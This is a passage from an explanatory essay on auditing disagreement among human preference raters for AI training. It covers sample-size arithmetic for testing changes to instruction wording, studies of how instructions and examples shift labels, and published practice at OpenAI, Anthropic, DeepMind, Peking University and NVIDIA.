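Labels also change because individual raters are inconsistent, especially when they have only a slight preference. For this reason, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong preferences. Contested comparisons probably attract many slight preferences, so their labels will change a good deal whatever the developer does.

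### How many comparisons the trial needs

Suppose 40 percent of the contested comparisons split 3–2 under the old wording, and the developer hopes to bring this down to 25 percent. If the two groups label different comparisons, each group needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.25 and p̄ is their average, 0.325. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent if the wordings are equally good, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the fall at 80 percent if it is real. The formula gives 152 comparisons per group, or 1,520 labels across both groups with five raters per comparison. Detecting a fall from 40 to 35 percent would take about 1,470 comparisons per group, which few developers would pay for.

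If both groups label the same comparisons, McNemar's test can be used to compare how many split 3–2 only under the old wording with how many do so only under the new one. Suppose 13 percent split under both wordings, 27 percent only under the old one and 12 percent only under the new one. The overall rates are still 40 and 25 percent, but 134 comparisons are now enough. With five raters per wording, they take 1,340 labels, only about 12 percent fewer than separate sets would need, because chance largely determines whether a particular five people split 3–2. The design helps more when contested comparisons are scarce, since the trial needs 134 of them instead of 304.

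Both calculations also assume that the results are independent, which isn't true when each rater labels many comparisons. A rater who dislikes lists will vote against them every time. If the developer is measuring the share of labels that match the intended answer, a common correction multiplies the required number of labels by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ measures how much more alike one rater's results are than those of different raters. With 50 labels per rater and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the trial needs about twice as many labels. Giving the same people more work soon stops helping. At that ρ, 15 raters can never supply more information than 15 / 0.02 = 750 independent labels, however long they continue. It is better to recruit more raters and give each of them less to do.

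Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, show how little a small trial can detect. They wrote eight versions of the instructions for extracting information from a picture and tested each with 15 crowd workers. Accuracy with one version differed from the control by 30 percentage points, short of the 32 required for statistical significance.

### A trial that randomized the question

Randomized trials of wording seem to be rare in preference labeling. A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 turned up none that used responses from an AI assistant. The closest is an experiment by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, in which people compared paths in a simple delivery game. All participants first learned how the game awards points. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three questions,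 with nine people answering each:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

People asked about immediate outcomes should choose the path with the higher score so far. People asked about decision-making should choose the path closer to the best possible play, even if its reward comes later. The researchers wrote a formula for each standard and measured how well it predicted people's choices. Asking about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the intended standard, while asking about decision-making produced a smaller shift that could easily have been due to chance.

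A second experiment, with ten people per question, added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. The researchers tried the wording "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would give weight to where the vehicle ended up. Choices moved slightly in that direction, but not significantly. They moved significantly towards judging the quality of the decision regardless of luck, which the researchers hadn't intended. With so few people and several tests, this result may be a fluke. But the researchers could notice it only because they had a separate measure for each standard, since agreement alone wouldn't have shown which standard people were using.

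Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained reward functions, the game's equivalent of a reward model, on the labels from each group. In the first experiment, labels from both reworded questions led to near-optimal play more often than labels from the neutral question. When the researchers instead trained people to apply a standard, with a worked example and practice, those taught to go by the score so far followed that standard much more closely than the control group. But the reward function learned from their labels performed comparatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to a limitation of the formula they used for learning. A developer with enough labels could train a small reward model on each group's data and test both against the intended answers.

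### Agreement on the wrong answer

Raters can agree more with each other without getting closer to what the developer wants. This can happen when the intended meaning is unusual, as shown by the majorities that gave the wrong answer in Pradhan and colleagues' image task. Raters may also replace a long rule with a short one that is easier to apply. Under Rule 5 of the revised necklace clause, they should prefer the response with less unnecessary detail if both responses help equally, but a rater in a hurry might remember this as "shorter wins".

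In this invented trial, the developer wants the shorter response to win in 70 of 100 comparisons and the longer to win in the other 30. Raters choose the intended response 65 percent of the time under the old wording. Under the new wording, they choose the shorter response 95 percent of the time, regardless of its merits.

| Measure | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Share of opposing pairs | 0.455 | 0.095 |
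| Labels that match the intended answer, all comparisons | 65% | 68% |
| Where the shorter response should win | 65% | 95% |
| Where the longer response should win | 65% | 5% |

Disagreement has almost vanished and the overall match has risen slightly, so a developer who saw only the first two rows might adopt the revision. The last row shows that raters learned the wrong rule from it. Developers should therefore include many comparisons in the trial where an obvious surface feature favors one response but the intended answer is the other, and report the results for those comparisons separately.

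Length is the first feature to check, followed by formatting and refusal language. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people's stated priorities relate to their ratings of AI responses, found that all three varied with the qualities people perceived in the responses. A rater who has forgotten the rule may therefore be tempted to judge by these features instead. The study didn't test instructions, so it can't show how often raters do this.

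Worked examples can also teach an unintended rule. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for which crowd workers had written questions after reading instructions with examples. On average, the most common word pattern in a dataset's examples appeared in 73 percent of those examples and in about 60 percent of the questions that workers wrote. In one set of questions about the duration of events, all three examples began with "How long", and 88 percent of the questions in the test data had the same pattern. When the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the dominant pattern became much less common, which is good evidence that the examples had encouraged it.

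The effect may be weaker in preference labeling, because a pattern of choices is harder to copy than a phrase in a question. But if the preferred response in every worked example is a numbered list, raters could reasonably infer that they should prefer lists. Adding more examples may not fix this. In several of the datasets, including one with 18 examples, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a large, diverse pool of examples and showing each worker a different random selection. In preference labeling, that could create new differences between raters, so it seems safer to give everyone the same examples and vary irrelevant features among them.

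The bias can also affect the test. In those datasets, the test questions followed the instruction patterns about as often as the training questions, and most of the smaller models scored better on questions with the pattern than without it. Similarly, if the people who wrote the necklace examples also write the trial's comparisons, the examples and comparisons may share accidental features, in which case raters who learned the wrong rule will appear to have learned the right one. Drawing the comparisons from real data avoids much of this problem.

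### New splits and changes elsewhere

Changing a clause can change which cases it covers, so raters may begin to disagree about cases they used to agree on. The revised necklace clause depends on the purpose behind a question, so raters may now disagree about a response that answers a factual question and adds useful background. Similarly, in one of Pradhan and colleagues' tasks, adding examples lowered accuracy on other ambiguous images.

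A random sample will contain few cases close to the new boundary, so the auditor has to write some or ask raters to propose them. Both groups should label these cases. If raters split on 20 percent of the comparisons under the old wording and 45 percent under the new, the revision has created a new ambiguity. The revision may still be worthwhile if such cases are rare in the real data and the old problem was common, but the writers should try to resolve the new ambiguity first.

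Ordinary comparisons can change for less obvious reasons. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), which studies how methods of collecting labels affect the models trained on them, cites survey research showing that people answer differently when asked if the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked if it should "allow" them. It also cites evidence that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. Preference labels involve both, so even a rewording that seems harmless could change them. For example, the rule that accuracy comes before detail might lead raters to reject good responses over trivial errors.

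Some labels will change by chance, even with identical instructions. If 80 percent of all raters would choose A, two separate groups of five will have different majorities about 11 percent of the time. For evenly divided comparisons, the figure is 50 percent. To measure the chance rate for the random sample, the auditor can have ten raters label each comparison under the old wording and split them at random into two groups of five. If majorities differ between those groups in 14 percent of comparisons, and between the old and new wordings in 15 percent, there is little reason to worry. A difference of 25 percent between the wordings would be a reason to check which comparisons changed and whether they moved towards the intended answers. The auditor should check the share of ties in the same way, because Rule 5 tells raters when to use them.

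### When instructions get longer

Clarifications accumulate, and the necklace clause has already grown from one sentence to five rules and two examples. Raters may welcome the added length. For *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017) had crowd workers rate the clarity of 7,100 tasks from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and found that tasks with longer descriptions tended to be rated clearer. But in a separate survey of 100 workers, some named "too many words" as a reason tasks are unclear.

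Instructions that seem clearer don't necessarily produce better labels. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested three versions of instructions on 864 people who outlined medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Some received a minimal text, others an extended text with counterexamples and unusual cases, and others the extended text with pictures. Professional annotators had said that comprehensive descriptions would help, yet the extended text alone brought no significant improvement over the minimal one. With pictures added, the odds of a severe error (an outline that missed the instrument entirely) were 0.37 times those with the minimal text, and the improvement came mainly on difficult images.

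The researchers tested the three versions one after another on separate groups instead of assigning people to versions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. The study also doesn't establish whether people skipped the extra text or read it and found it useless. Still, the results suggest that describing an unusual case in words may not be enough, and that the necklace examples may help raters more than the rules they illustrate. Pradhan and colleagues found short written labels more helpful than pictures for deciding what counts as a dog, so the best form probably depends on whether raters need to recognize something or understand a policy.

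Long instructions may also drive people away. In Wu and Quinn's experiment, the version that explained the criteria for accepting work had 199 words, while the others averaged about 91. The share of workers who took up the task after viewing it was 45 percentage points lower with this version than with the control. Wu and Quinn tentatively attribute this to length, although the mention of rejected work may also have put people off.

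Losing raters partway through can bias the trial, because random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. If the new wording is longer and impatient raters leave when they see it, the remaining raters will be more careful, and the wording will look better than it is. The same bias can arise if the auditor removes raters who fail an attention check and more of them fail under one wording. The auditor should report how many raters each group lost and, where possible, show raters the instructions only after they have agreed to do the work.

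None of these studies measured how carefully people read, but demanding instructions can tire people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained participants in one game and then had them compare paths in another. Participants who had learned the harder standard reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned the easier one, and their choices were no closer to the harder standard than the control group's. Fatigue may not fully explain this result, because the control group was already fairly close to that standard.

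To check whether raters have absorbed the rules, an auditor can include comparisons that a single, easy rule decides. If a user asks for one sentence and a response supplies five paragraphs, Rule 4 decides the comparison unless the short answer would mislead. Raters who get such comparisons wrong have probably overlooked or forgotten the rule. The trial could also include a third group that receives only the first two rules and the examples. If that group matches the intended answers as often as the group with all five rules, including on comparisons with factual errors and requests for short answers, the developer can drop the other three rules.

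## What developers report about their own practice

Developers have published something about nearly every step of a disagreement audit, but none of the accounts below traces a comparison from the raters' disagreement to a tested clarification of the instructions. Developers report how many raters saw the same comparison, how often the raters agreed and, sometimes, when the instructions changed. Readers usually have to infer whether a particular disagreement led to a particular change.

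### OpenAI's summarization projects

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers compared raters' choices with their own. Freelancers chose the best of several texts, and the labeling company Scale mixed in benchmark items to track each person's performance. Raters picked the same text as one of the authors 44 percent of the time on a sentiment task and 38 percent of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. People picking at random from several texts would agree less than half the time, so these figures are better than they look. The researchers had earlier asked for ratings from 1 to 10 but stopped because those made raters' performance hard to judge.

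The next project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), came closer to an audit. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to make comparisons, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. When they later wanted scores for qualities such as accuracy and coverage, they labeled a small set to find points of confusion, wrote instructions, and had a few raters try them out. They then added answers to common questions from the first raters.

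One of those questions was probably about when to give a 6 for accuracy. The published scale describes scores of 1, 4, 5 and 7. A summary that adds anything to the original post can score at most 5, and one with no incorrect statements or misleading implications scores 7. That leaves little room for a 6, and the instructions refer anyone confused about it to the list of answers.

Once large-scale labeling began, disagreement served a different purpose, which was to help raters improve their labels. Most comparisons went to one rater, but 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could show raters the cases on which they had disagreed. Raters also had a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls for discussing difficult cases. All of this could clear up a rater's misunderstanding, but it didn't change the wording of the instructions. The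 instructions even depend on this kind of feedback. They list the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, but state that there are no firm rules for trading them off and that raters will learn how to do so "through practice and feedback on our website". A rater who joined later would have to learn the same unwritten rules.

The agreement figures suggest that the researchers hadn't fully settled the rule themselves. On one set of summaries, they agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (±4 points), and raters agreed with them 77 percent of the time (±2 points), rates too close to tell apart. When the researchers had discussed the comparisons, their agreement was about 95 percent. Discussion may have brought out facts that someone had missed, produced a shared reading of the rule, or persuaded the less confident person. The published figures don't show which of these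 happened, and only a shared reading would call for a change to the instructions.

The researchers also checked whether raters' standards were drifting. Most batches included comparisons between the same two kinds of summary, and the researchers tracked how often raters preferred one kind over the other. The rate stayed roughly constant. This check would catch a general change in standards, but probably not a change in how raters read one rarely used clause.

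OpenAI's follow-up, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), often had a second rater comment on the first rater's work and let the first respond. Its published guidelines penalize summaries for "gratuitously including small details" and also for omitting important ones. Two raters could disagree about which details of a novel are important, just as they could about which details are unnecessary in the invented example of advice about a necklace. Exchanging comments would reveal the two readings, but someone would still have to write down which one applies.

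### Amended instructions at InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that about 40 contractors produced the training data and that the researchers "amended instructions when they were confusing or inconsistent". The researchers also answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. But they don't explain how they noticed the confusion, which clauses had caused it, or whether raters agreed more often after the changes.

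The researchers do give a reason for one change. Early in the project, raters had to mark whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether a response denigrated a protected class or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. This is the clearest case in these papers of a developer replacing an unworkable clause, although it concerned labels for single responses rather than comparisons. The replacement also changed what the labels measured, since a response can be harmful without fitting any of the narrower descriptions.

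The instructions for the final evaluation show how much a developer can settle in writing. For most tasks, raters had to put being truthful and harmless above being helpful, unless one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. If both responses were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, raters had to consider which was more likely to harm the user, and mark a tie if they couldn't tell.

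It also left raters to decide what "much more" and "slightly less" meant. For borderline cases, it told them to ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, that is a descriptive question inside a prescriptive instruction. Because the question asks for raters' own preferences, two raters could follow the instruction perfectly and still choose opposite responses.

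The order of priority was different during training, when helpfulness ranked above truthfulness and harmlessness. The same team produced the training data and the main evaluations, so a rater who kept applying the old order during evaluation would have made mistakes that looked like ordinary disagreement. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason to record the version of the instructions with every label.

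In a voluntary survey, all 19 raters who responded agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made their task clear. Yet the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other on only 72.6 percent of comparisons. Raters can find ambiguous wording clear because each may see only one reading of it. Developers therefore can't use a clarity survey in place of having several raters label the same comparisons.

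A separate group of raters who hadn't taken the screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 percent. The two groups may have judged different material, so the difference isn't evidence that screening lowered agreement. But it does show that one can learn little about the quality of raters or their instructions from a single agreement figure.

The researchers acknowledge that they usually collected one label per comparison to save money, and that more labels could have helped them find where raters disagreed. They also suspect that by telling raters to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, they unintentionally trained the model to hedge on some simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. If so, raters may all have followed the instruction as written, in which case an audit of their disagreements would have missed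 the problem.

### Anthropic's decision to leave the definitions to raters

Anthropic took the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), largely letting raters define "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. At each turn of a conversation with a model, raters chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make the dataset as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one.

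This is a defensible choice for a developer who wants to learn what people prefer. It also helped that the rater had written the question. Someone who asked this assistant about a gold or silver necklace would know whether they wanted a quick answer or help choosing a present, so they would find it much easier to judge what was "unnecessary". A second rater who judged the same comparison later would have to guess, so overlap labels would be harder to interpret in this setup, because a disagreement could come from what only the original rater knew.

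Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed about 63 percent of the time, which the researchers call poor compared with similar projects. The missing definitions may well have contributed, but there are other possible causes. Anthropic selected its main raters for the quality and variety of their writing, not for their agreement with anyone, and the conversations differed from those in OpenAI's work. To test the effect of definitions fairly, researchers could give some raters a definition and others none, and have both groups judge the same conversations.

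The researchers did tell raters that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to check many facts, and raters often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. Of the four causes, this is mainly rater error or a hard comparison, because the honesty clause was clear enough but following it required more fact-checking than the job really demanded.

The researchers also came to regret asking raters to choose the more harmful response in conversations meant to provoke harm. Those conversations became steadily worse as a result, and the researchers believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend asking for the better response instead. They traced the problem through the model's training, and perfect agreement among raters about which response was more harmful would not have revealed it.

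### Splitting one judgment into several

DeepMind split the rating task for its dialogue assistant Sparrow into smaller questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reproduces the screens that raters used. Before choosing a response, raters said whether the reply needed outside knowledge, whether each response was plausible, and whether its evidence supported it. An auditor could use such answers to interpret disagreements. If two raters choose opposite responses and also disagree about whether the evidence supports one of them, the comparison may be hard or one rater may have made a mistake. If they give the same answers to the smaller questions, the auditor can look at how each rater weighed those answers.

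In another task, DeepMind gave raters a single rule and asked them to steer Sparrow into breaking it. One rule was "Do not make assumptions about the user, only draw conclusions supported by the dialogue." The task resembles Pradhan and colleagues' search for ambiguous images. The raters were looking for faults in the assistant, but their conversations could also reveal unclear wording in the rule. If a man asks what to buy his wife and the assistant suggests women's jewelry, some raters would call the suggestion a conclusion supported by the dialogue, and others an assumption about her taste.

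In *Safe RLHF* (2023), researchers at Peking University compared separate judgments of helpfulness and safety with a single combined preference, collecting both kinds of label for the same round of responses.

| Question | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | 69.00% |
| Which response is safer? | 66.53% |
| Which response is better overall? | 61.65% |

(The questions in this table are paraphrased.) Researchers also inspected 10 percent of the labels. They approved at least 90 percent of those when raters judged the qualities separately, and fewer than 80 percent when raters gave a combined preference. This is stronger evidence than agreement alone because it includes the researchers' own view of the correct label.

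Raters probably agree less on the combined question because it asks about two qualities that can conflict. A detailed answer to a dangerous request can be more helpful and less safe, so a rater who must choose one response has to decide which quality matters more. Asking separately removes that decision, so the higher agreement doesn't mean that anyone has clarified how to make it. *Safe RLHF* sets the balance between helpfulness and safety during training, which is probably better for a developer with a policy on the matter.

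The same university's *BeaverTails* (2023) includes the document that raters used to classify answers as safe or unsafe. Many of the document's entries look like decisions on boundary cases. It lists harmless abbreviations as examples of slang that isn't foul language. Its privacy rule allows reasonable public information about public figures, but requires a model to refuse to give personal details even about a user's relatives, because it can't know who they are.

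The instructions also tell raters to consider the question and the answer together, and emphasize this with an exclamation mark. A dangerous question with a careful answer counts as safe. The writer may have added the emphasis because earlier raters had marked answers unsafe because of the questions, but could equally have anticipated the mistake. Published instructions rarely include the disagreements that led to a developer's decisions.

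### NVIDIA: clarifying and filtering together

NVIDIA has published more about its raters than most developers have. Wang and colleagues complained in 2024 that most leading models came without detailed information about their preference data. Meta, for example, had disclosed the size of its datasets (over 1 million comparisons for Llama 2 and 10 million training samples for Llama 3) but not the details they wanted.

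NVIDIA's first dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), used about 200 raters, who took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. But only one rater labeled each response, so the labels couldn't show where raters disagreed. HelpSteer2 used at least three raters per response. Its first labels had low agreement, and the researchers worked with their vendor, Scale AI, to clarify how the guidelines applied to edge cases. Two of the questions they settled were whether a coherence rating should take earlier turns into account and how to judge helpfulness when the user's instructions are unclear.

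An audit should find gaps like these. Agreement rose afterwards on all five qualities that raters scored. The table gives the weighted kappa of the first labels and how much it rose at each later stage.

| Quality | Kappa of first labels | Rise after improvements | Further rise after the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 |
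| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 |

The table can't show how much better the instructions had become, because the rise after improvements combines the clarifications with several other changes. The researchers kept only the three labels that agreed most, at least two people reviewed each label, and the vendor removed the work of raters who often disagreed with others. Correctness improved as much as helpfulness, although neither clarification the researchers name concerns correctness. This suggests that selecting labels and raters caused much of the rise. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the named clarifications were only examples and scores for correctness and helpfulness were closely related.

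NVIDIA continued to filter in its next dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters, with three to five raters for each. Raters chose a response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote one or two sentences to justify the choice. The researchers then kept the three labels that agreed most and excluded the comparison if those three were still more than 2 points apart. These invented votes show what the rule does, with A and B standing for the two responses:

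| Original votes | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| Three raters call A better, two call B better | Drops the two votes for B and records full agreement on A |
| Two raters call A better, one calls B better | Excludes the comparison |
| Two raters call A slightly better, one calls B slightly better | Records a tie, which the reward model doesn't train on |

The first case matters most for an audit, because a closely contested comparison appears unanimous in the dataset. Any five votes between two options include at least three for the same option, so this kind of selection can produce agreement even if every rater guesses. HelpSteer3's weighted kappa of 0.890 therefore measures agreement among the labels kept after filtering, and the researchers attribute part of it to that filtering. This kappa is not evidence that raters found the instructions clear, though the dataset may still be excellent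 for training.

The researchers explain that large disagreements suggest that the task is too subjective or that raters missed something important. These are a value difference and a rater error, respectively. The researchers don't list unclear wording as a cause, even though the work on HelpSteer2 had included clarifying edge cases. The rule treats large disagreements the same way whatever their cause. One rater who marks both responses invalid is also enough to remove a comparison, although a single such mark might point to a vague definition of "invalid".

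HelpSteer3 contains another possible sign of raters reading the same instructions differently. Scale AI managed the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and a company called Translated managed the raters for prompts in other languages. The combined labels from Scale AI's raters cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while those from Translated's raters cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the responses more alike. Agreement within each group was high, so neither group's kappa can distinguish these explanations, but having both groups judge the same comparisons could.

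OpenAI's experience is a reason to question heavy filtering. In its 2020 summarization project, leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't improve the reward model, and including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them. NVIDIA excluded about half of all the labels collected for HelpSteer2, reasoning that noisy labels can confuse a model. The two companies filtered by different criteria and on different tasks, so both may have been right about their own data. A developer can train on the filtered labels and still keep the rest for an audit.

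The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out comparisons with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues, who included three of the dataset's creators, later went back to the full set for *Diverging Preferences* and sorted the disagreements by cause, after the labeling was over. Their categories did not include unclear instructions, so the analysis could inform how developers train and evaluate models, but it wasn't designed to show NVIDIA which clause of the instructions to rewrite.

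### What annotation teams told interviewers

Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten people for about an hour each in November and December 2025 to learn about decisions that researchers don't think worth mentioning in their papers. All ten had labeled data, and nine had also managed labeling projects. They held research roles in North America, although several had worked on projects in industry labs. Five worked in law, three in education and two in general machine learning. The study doesn't identify any of them as having worked on preference comparisons, so it is evidence about labeling teams in general rather than AI developers.

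Nine of the ten participants mentioned subjectivity, eight mentioned errors, and seven mentioned ambiguous instructions. Only two mentioned items that lacked the necessary information. These counts don't measure how much of the disagreement each problem caused. Participants mostly described errors as honest mistakes, caused by fatigue or by shortcuts such as judging sentiment from keywords. Three believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but they still had to settle on one label because what they were building required it.

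Seven participants calculated agreement between labelers. Several of them doubted that it measured quality but felt that other people wouldn't accept their data without a high figure. Very few had ever asked someone to label the same item twice. "I don't know that that's ever been done," one said. A team that only compares labelers with each other can't tell whether they consistently differ or are each inconsistent, and it has an incentive to raise the agreement figure by any available means.

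One participant's team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting each other, which made it hard to decide whether an exchange contained one instance or three. The team decided to code larger stretches of text to increase agreement. The new rule was easier to apply, but it counted a stereotype only once even if it came up three times in an exchange. The participant pointed out that repetition affects how listeners respond, so the new rule left out information that was relevant to the project.

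Another participant had tested the wording before anyone used it, by asking people who knew the underlying theory to rate each code for clarity, brevity, practicality and fit with the theory. This resembles having the people responsible for preference instructions review a draft, and it can catch a rule that is clear but wrong. It is less likely to reveal that a rule can be read in two ways, because each reviewer can find the rule clear under their own reading, as InstructGPT's raters could with their instructions.

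### Which steps developers document

The table below compares the published accounts with the steps of an audit. A dash means nothing described in this section documents the step. The table omits Sparrow, *BeaverTails* and the first HelpSteer because the material above shows how their raters worked, not how the researchers dealt with disagreements.

| Developer and project | Overlap | Agreement figures | Sorting by cause | Revision of wording | Check afterwards |
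|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summarization (2020) | 10–20% of each rater's questions | 72% between raters in the training data | – | Discussed disagreements before drafting; added answers to questions | Trial with a few raters; watch for drift |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Some; most comparisons had one rater | 72.6% between raters | – | Amended confusing or inconsistent instructions | Survey on clarity, not tied to a revision |
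| Anthropic (2022) | Researchers relabeled a sample | About 63% between researchers and raters | – | – | – |
| Peking University, Safe RLHF (2023) | Yes | 61.65–69.00% between raters | – | Split one question into two | Compared both versions on agreement and researchers' approval |
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer2 (2024) | 3–5 raters | Kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness at first, 0.791 at the end | Later, in *Diverging Preferences* | Clarified edge cases | Measured agreement again, after filtering as well |
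| NVIDIA, HelpSteer3 (2025) | 3–5 raters | Kappa of 0.890 after filtering | – | Added rules for code and other languages | – |

Every row includes an agreement figure, which is the easiest step to document. Sorting disagreements by cause is the step reported least often. Without it, a developer can't know whether amending the instructions was the right remedy, and outsiders can't know whether the developer considered any other. The last column also contains less evidence than it appears to. Its only comparison of two versions of the task, from Peking University, tested a different question rather than a clearer wording of the same one.

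An empty cell doesn't show that a developer skipped the step. Eight of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had checked by hand whether labels seemed right, but they did so informally and hadn't documented or published the checks. A developer's staff could easily sort fifty disagreements in a spreadsheet, fix two sentences in the instructions and never mention it in a paper. Companies may also prefer to keep their instructions from competitors. The OpenAI and Anthropic papers in this table are at least four years old, so they are weak evidence of what either company does now. The outside researchers who stress-tested OpenAI's Model Spec could identify clauses that models interpreted differently, but they couldn't see how OpenAI's staff handle such clauses.
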